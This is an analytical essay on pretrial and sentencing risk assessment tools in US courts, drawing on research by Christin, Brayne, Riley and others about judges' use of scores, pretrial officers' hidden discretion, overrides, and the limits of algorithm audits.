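The Dane County result and Christin's findings conflict less than they seem to. The PSA printout produced a net change in about one in 18 Dane County cases, and a judge whose decisions change that rarely could honestly tell an interviewer that scores make no difference. The small average effect is also compatible with Christin's finding that many judges did not use the scores, because some judges may follow the tool while others never look at it.

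What judges receive also makes a difference. Kentucky's legislature told them which decision it preferred, whereas the box in Pennsylvania only indicated that they might order a report. The risk label alone also seems to have influenced judges in Kentucky. Albright found that they were about 10 percentage points more likely to release defendants just on the low side of the boundary between low and moderate risk, even though both groups got the same recommendation.

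Bail judges may find a score more useful than sentencing judges, because they decide within minutes and already have to consider the risks that the tool estimates. Most of the judges Pruss interviewed did not treat the general risk of reoffending as central when sentencing. However, this difference between bail and sentencing can't explain Christin's result, because the tool in the courtroom she studied with Brayne was also for pretrial decisions.

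Timing explains only some of the differences. Support and attention faded in Kentucky, and the Virginia tool also lost influence, so a researcher who arrived late might find judges ignoring a tool they had once used. In Pennsylvania, however, judges seem never to have used the tool.

Researchers have usually studied either interviews or court records, which makes it hard to check what judges say against what they do. Pennsylvania is an exception. Judges there told Pruss that they ignored the tool, and the Commission's figures on pre-sentence reports suggest that they did. Christin's interviews have not been checked in this way.

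## Where does discretion go, and who can be held to account?

Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive tools "do not replace, but rather displace discretion", moving it to less visible and therefore less accountable parts of an organisation. Later interviews show that pretrial officers make many choices out of public view, but not that judges used to make those choices.

People can only challenge a decision they know about. When a judge detains someone at a bail hearing, lawyers for both sides are usually there, and the defence can object. But if an officer in a jail interview room decides that the same person doesn't count as employed, nobody else may know that it was a close call, and the defence lawyer sees only a higher score.

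Someone may still be able to check a decision that the public can't see. A pretrial officer's supervisor, for example, can read the files and ask questions. The displacement of discretion is most worrying where supervisors don't check either.

### The Sentencing Guidelines

Christin compares risk assessment tools with an earlier attempt to make judges more consistent, the federal Sentencing Guidelines. According to *Datafication of Law*, the Guidelines imposed uniform rules in 1987 on decisions that judges had based on the individual case. A table matched the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history to a range of months in prison, and judges normally had to choose a sentence within that range.

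A rule that limited judges' discretion gave prosecutors more power, because prosecutors could influence the sentencing range by choosing the charge. If the police catch a man with a bag of drugs, the prosecutor can charge him with possession, which carries a low range, or with intent to distribute, which carries a higher one. If he is convicted of the more serious offence, a judge who thinks the higher range unjust can do little more than pick the bottom of it. The prosecutor can also offer the lesser charge in return for a guilty plea, negotiated outside the courtroom.

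Slobogin (2024) describes a similar division of power in states with determinate sentencing, where the law sets a range for each offence. Prosecutors in effect set the range by choosing the charge, and judges choose a sentence within it. Slobogin sees benefits in risk assessment but thinks states can't fully realise them without changing this structure.

The federal Sentencing Guidelines are an imperfect comparison for risk scores because they bound judges until 2005, when the Supreme Court's Booker decision made them advisory, whereas judges have generally been free to override risk assessment tools from the start. A judge who ignores a recommendation has lost no discretion, so there may be none to shift to anyone else. The Guidelines also probably explain only part of the leverage prosecutors gained, since the mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences that Congress passed in 1986 gave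 them the same kind.

The comparison is more useful for the questions Christin draws from it: who enters the data, who reads the result, and who can change it. The readers include prosecutors as well as judges, and Christin and colleagues noted in 2015 that designers meant the tools to help both. Answering the other two questions requires visiting the offices where officers produce the scores.

### One score in Virginia

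Riley conducted 74 interviews and visited eight jurisdictions. The first 26 interviews were with supervisors and data analysts in 11 states, most of whom worked at agencies that had won grants to reduce jail populations. The other 48 were in Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies use the same tool and the same database under one state department, so different tools can't explain differences between them. Riley reached staff at 22 of the agencies, spoke to 16 public defenders, shadowed officers, attended bail hearings and visited two jails.

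An imaginary case illustrates where officers make choices. The defendant faces a nonviolent felony charge, works 25 hours a week and had a drug problem some years ago.

Before a defendant can get a score, a pretrial officer must interview him, and jail staff control access to him. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff falsely reported that defendants had declined interviews, to save themselves the trouble of arranging them. One pretrial manager raised the problem with the sheriff and concluded that he could do little about it. The pretrial officer may also decide that a defendant is too intoxicated or hostile to interview. A defendant who isn't interviewed gets no score, and a judge may take the missing score as a sign that he refused to cooperate.

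If the interview goes ahead, the officer asks about work. One officer told Riley that the question was about how people structure their time, and required 20 hours a week. A colleague in the same agency said that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs didn't count. Whether the man counts as employed therefore depends on which officer interviews him.

His drug problem is no easier to classify. The state's manual lists possible signs of a history of drug abuse, including treatment "in the past", without a time limit. One officer looked for explicit evidence, such as drug counselling, a conviction or a failed test under supervision. An officer in another jurisdiction relied entirely on conversation. She pointed out that "a while" can mean two or three years to an officer and three days to an addict.

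These officers may all have been applying the rules as they understood them. But another officer openly described going back to the answers on employment and drugs when a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation for release and one against it, to "play with it and change it to see where it falls". The change usually made no difference. When it did, the officer sometimes let it stand if it seemed legitimate. Christin had found the same kind of gaming among probation officers.

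The points then determine a risk level, and a table called the Praxis combines that level with the type of charge to give a recommendation. The charge matters somewhat as it did under the Guidelines, because the same defendant with the same score can get a different recommendation if the police or a prosecutor choose a more serious charge.

Finally, the officer can disagree with the recommendation. A formal override requires a short written justification, and state guidelines tell officers not to override more than 15 percent of recommendations. But an officer can leave the recommendation alone and describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in writing, which doesn't count as an override. With 200 cases, an officer could formally override 30 and describe such circumstances in any of the other 170. The state also doesn't seem to enforce the limit strictly. It questioned one officer who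 used overrides liberally, but never sanctioned him.

The finished report goes to the court, and judges and prosecutors in Virginia can read it before the hearing. Not every officer uses the freedom to intervene. One told Riley that nobody should override the tool, because it works best when staff follow it faithfully.

Tools without an interview leave fewer choices, but still some. The PSA counts prior violent convictions, so someone has to decide which local crimes are violent. The pretrial manager of a rural county told Riley that counties in her state calculated PSA scores differently. Some received finished scores from the state, some received the value of each factor, and others worked from raw data. The state agency had told them to use the software's fields in whatever way made most sense to them. The published list of nine factors doesn't show which crimes count as violent or how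 each county calculates its scores.

### Did discretion move, or was it always there?

Riley writes that overrides shift critical decisions from courtrooms to jail cells. The interviews show that officers have discretion now, but to show that it moved, a researcher would need to know what judges and officers did before the tool arrived. Virginia's tool was about two decades old when Riley's article appeared. Officers who now choose between 20 and 30 hours may once have made recommendations without any scoring form. If so, the discretion Riley found is what remained after the tool reduced it.

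Alternatively, officers may have had little influence before they began producing scores with the tool. Judges could still override those scores, so the tool may have given officers new discretion without taking any from judges.

To test convincingly whether discretion moves from judges to officers, researchers would measure how much a defendant's chance of release depends on which judge hears the case and which officer prepares the file, both before and after a court adopts a tool. If discretion does move, the judge should matter less after adoption and the officer more. Researchers would also need to check similar courts without the tool, to see whether the same change was happening there anyway. Courts would have to assign defendants to judges and officers more or less at random, because otherwise an officer who handles harder cases could look harsher.

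Researchers could make smaller checks in courts that already have a tool, such as asking two officers to score the same defendants independently. A database that kept every version of an answer would show how often officers change one and in which direction. An unusual number of scores just below a cutoff would suggest that officers were adjusting answers to keep people under it. These checks would show how much officers affect scores now, but not what happened before the tool.

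The Guidelines are easier to study in this way because researchers can compare cases from before and after the rules tightened in 1987 and loosened in 2005.

Whether the officer's power is old or new matters for reform, though it makes little difference to a defendant. Abandoning the tool might bring some discretion back to the courtroom if the tool moved it out, but if officers had that discretion all along, they would keep it.

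### Who answers for a recommendation?

Pretrial officers' duties include looking after defendants' wellbeing and reporting defendants' misconduct to the court, and the state often funds their agencies. It is not obvious whom the officers should answer to when these duties conflict.

Some officers use an override to pass responsibility to the judge. One told Riley that they recommended against release in rape cases, whatever the tool recommended, because they feared being blamed if the defendant raped someone else. The officer preferred to "let the judge override me". The judge then has to go against the officer's advice to release the defendant, and can cite that advice if she detains him.

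One agency printed a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect the personal or professional opinion of anyone at the agency. The agency added the disclaimer after prosecutors made officers feel personally to blame for recommendations, most often in cases of domestic violence or child sex offences. But the disclaimer is misleading, because officers' opinions can affect the answers that produce the recommendation.

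A defendant who wants to know why he is in jail could therefore get an unhelpful answer from everyone. The judge can point to the recommendation, the agency can point to the software, and the developer can say that the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

Riley classifies overrides by whether a policy governs them, whether they leave a record that identifies the officer, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. In Virginia, a formal override comes with a written reason that the court can read, but a quiet change to an answer on the assessment has no such explanation. Strict limits on formal overrides could therefore encourage officers to reach the same decision by changing answers, which is harder to trace.

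### What an audit misses

An audit of the formula would find nothing wrong with either score for the man who works 25 hours a week, because the software would add up the points correctly both times. The difference between the scores would come from the officers.

An accuracy audit compares scores with what defendants later did. It may show that the scores predict badly, but not whether the formula or the data entry caused the errors. If officers adjust borderline cases and their hunches are good, the recorded scores will predict better than the formula would have alone, so the audit may make the formula look better than it is. The audit also doesn't show how judges use the scores. Esthappan found that bail judges use them selectively, so an accurate score may influence one case and have no effect on the next.

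Christin mentions a proposal for "model cards", short documents that report a model's performance on measures such as bias and fairness. A card for Virginia's tool could show whether it predicts equally well for Black and white defendants, but wouldn't show that two colleagues define employment differently. She also cites the anthropologist Nick Seaver's objection that audits can reinforce the idea that an algorithm is a black box, because auditors look only at how inputs relate to outputs.

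These criticisms apply to audits of code and accuracy, but an auditor could also visit an agency, sample completed forms and ask a second officer to repeat the interviews. That would reveal some of the differences Riley found, although it would cost more than testing a spreadsheet.

Some experts have proposed regular audits, and others a government oversight agency. Christin told Stanford News that these measures might solve some of the problems of opacity, but not all. She saw no clear way to make algorithms completely transparent for now, and added that designers do not always follow closely how organisations use their tools. Her doubt about transparency applies less to the PSA, because its factors are published, but her point about designers still applies to it.

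Christin's answer is ethnography. Her 2020 essay borrows the idea of "enrollment" from the sociologist Michel Callon, who studied an attempt to cultivate scallops in France's bay of St Brieuc. Marine biologists persuaded fishermen to stop harvesting for a while, and the scallop larvae had to attach to collectors. The project collapsed when later larvae failed to grow there and the fishermen went back to fishing. A risk score also depends on people continuing to cooperate, from the jail staff who fetch the defendant to the judge who reads the report.

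The essay recommends three research strategies:

- Refraction means following how a tool changes in use. Some newsrooms dismissed audience figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as democratic feedback. Riley's work in Virginia is similar, since it follows one tool through many agencies.
- Comparison means studying different tools or organisations side by side to find out what is particular to each, as Christin and Brayne did with police and courts.
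- Triangulation, as Christin uses the word, means using algorithms to help collect evidence about people. When she and a colleague studied YouTube channels that cover celebrity feuds, they used the site's recommendations to find more people to interview. In a court, a researcher could use override records to find officers who depart from the tool very often or never, and ask both groups why.

These strategies can uncover practices that an audit of the code would miss, but they don't hold anyone accountable for a decision. One of the officers in Riley's study changed answers in borderline cases, but the officers spoke anonymously, so we don't know which one. Someone with the authority to demand the files would have to find out.

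### The costs of tighter control

Kentucky has gone further than Virginia towards removing officers' choices altogether. It uses the PSA, which requires no interview, and staff in state-run call centres calculate the scores. These staff are easier to train and supervise because they work in one organisation.

Even so, Kentucky's officers have discretion at a later stage. The state's Supreme Court directs them to write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct, drug and alcohol history, criminal record and court attendance. An officer can encourage a judge to override the recommendation by choosing what to emphasise. In another jurisdiction, the head of pretrial services brought cake to judges' meetings and found a way to add her supervisors' written accounts to the papers judges review. Riley's source said the accounts were "not based in science or best practices".

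Riley also warns that suppressing discretion requires closer surveillance of staff and reduces their autonomy. Brayne and Christin found that fear of surveillance contributed to resistance, so closer monitoring might lead some officers to hide their choices better.

Officers' judgement can be valuable too, especially in unusual cases. One officer described a person with no criminal record who is charged with arson. The tool recommends release, and the officer would agree, but only with a plan arranged with local community services. Developers have few such cases to learn from, so an officer may notice something the formula can't take into account.

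The same freedom can also keep people in jail. Another officer recommended detention for homeless daily heroin users because she feared they would die if released. The tool does not estimate the risk of overdose. Riley notes that a different officer with the same concern might recommend release and drug counselling.

A compromise would be to let officers depart from the tool but make their choices easier to trace. The database could keep the original answer, the change and the reason, and the defence could see all three. This would create more paperwork and surveillance, and it wouldn't capture an opinion an officer forms before typing the first answer.

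Riley prefers larger reforms, including a presumption that people go home before trial, support services that don't report to the courts, and treatment programmes that people can enter instead of being arrested. These reforms could reduce the number of people whose freedom depends on a score, but someone in the courts would still have to decide who is an exception to the presumption.
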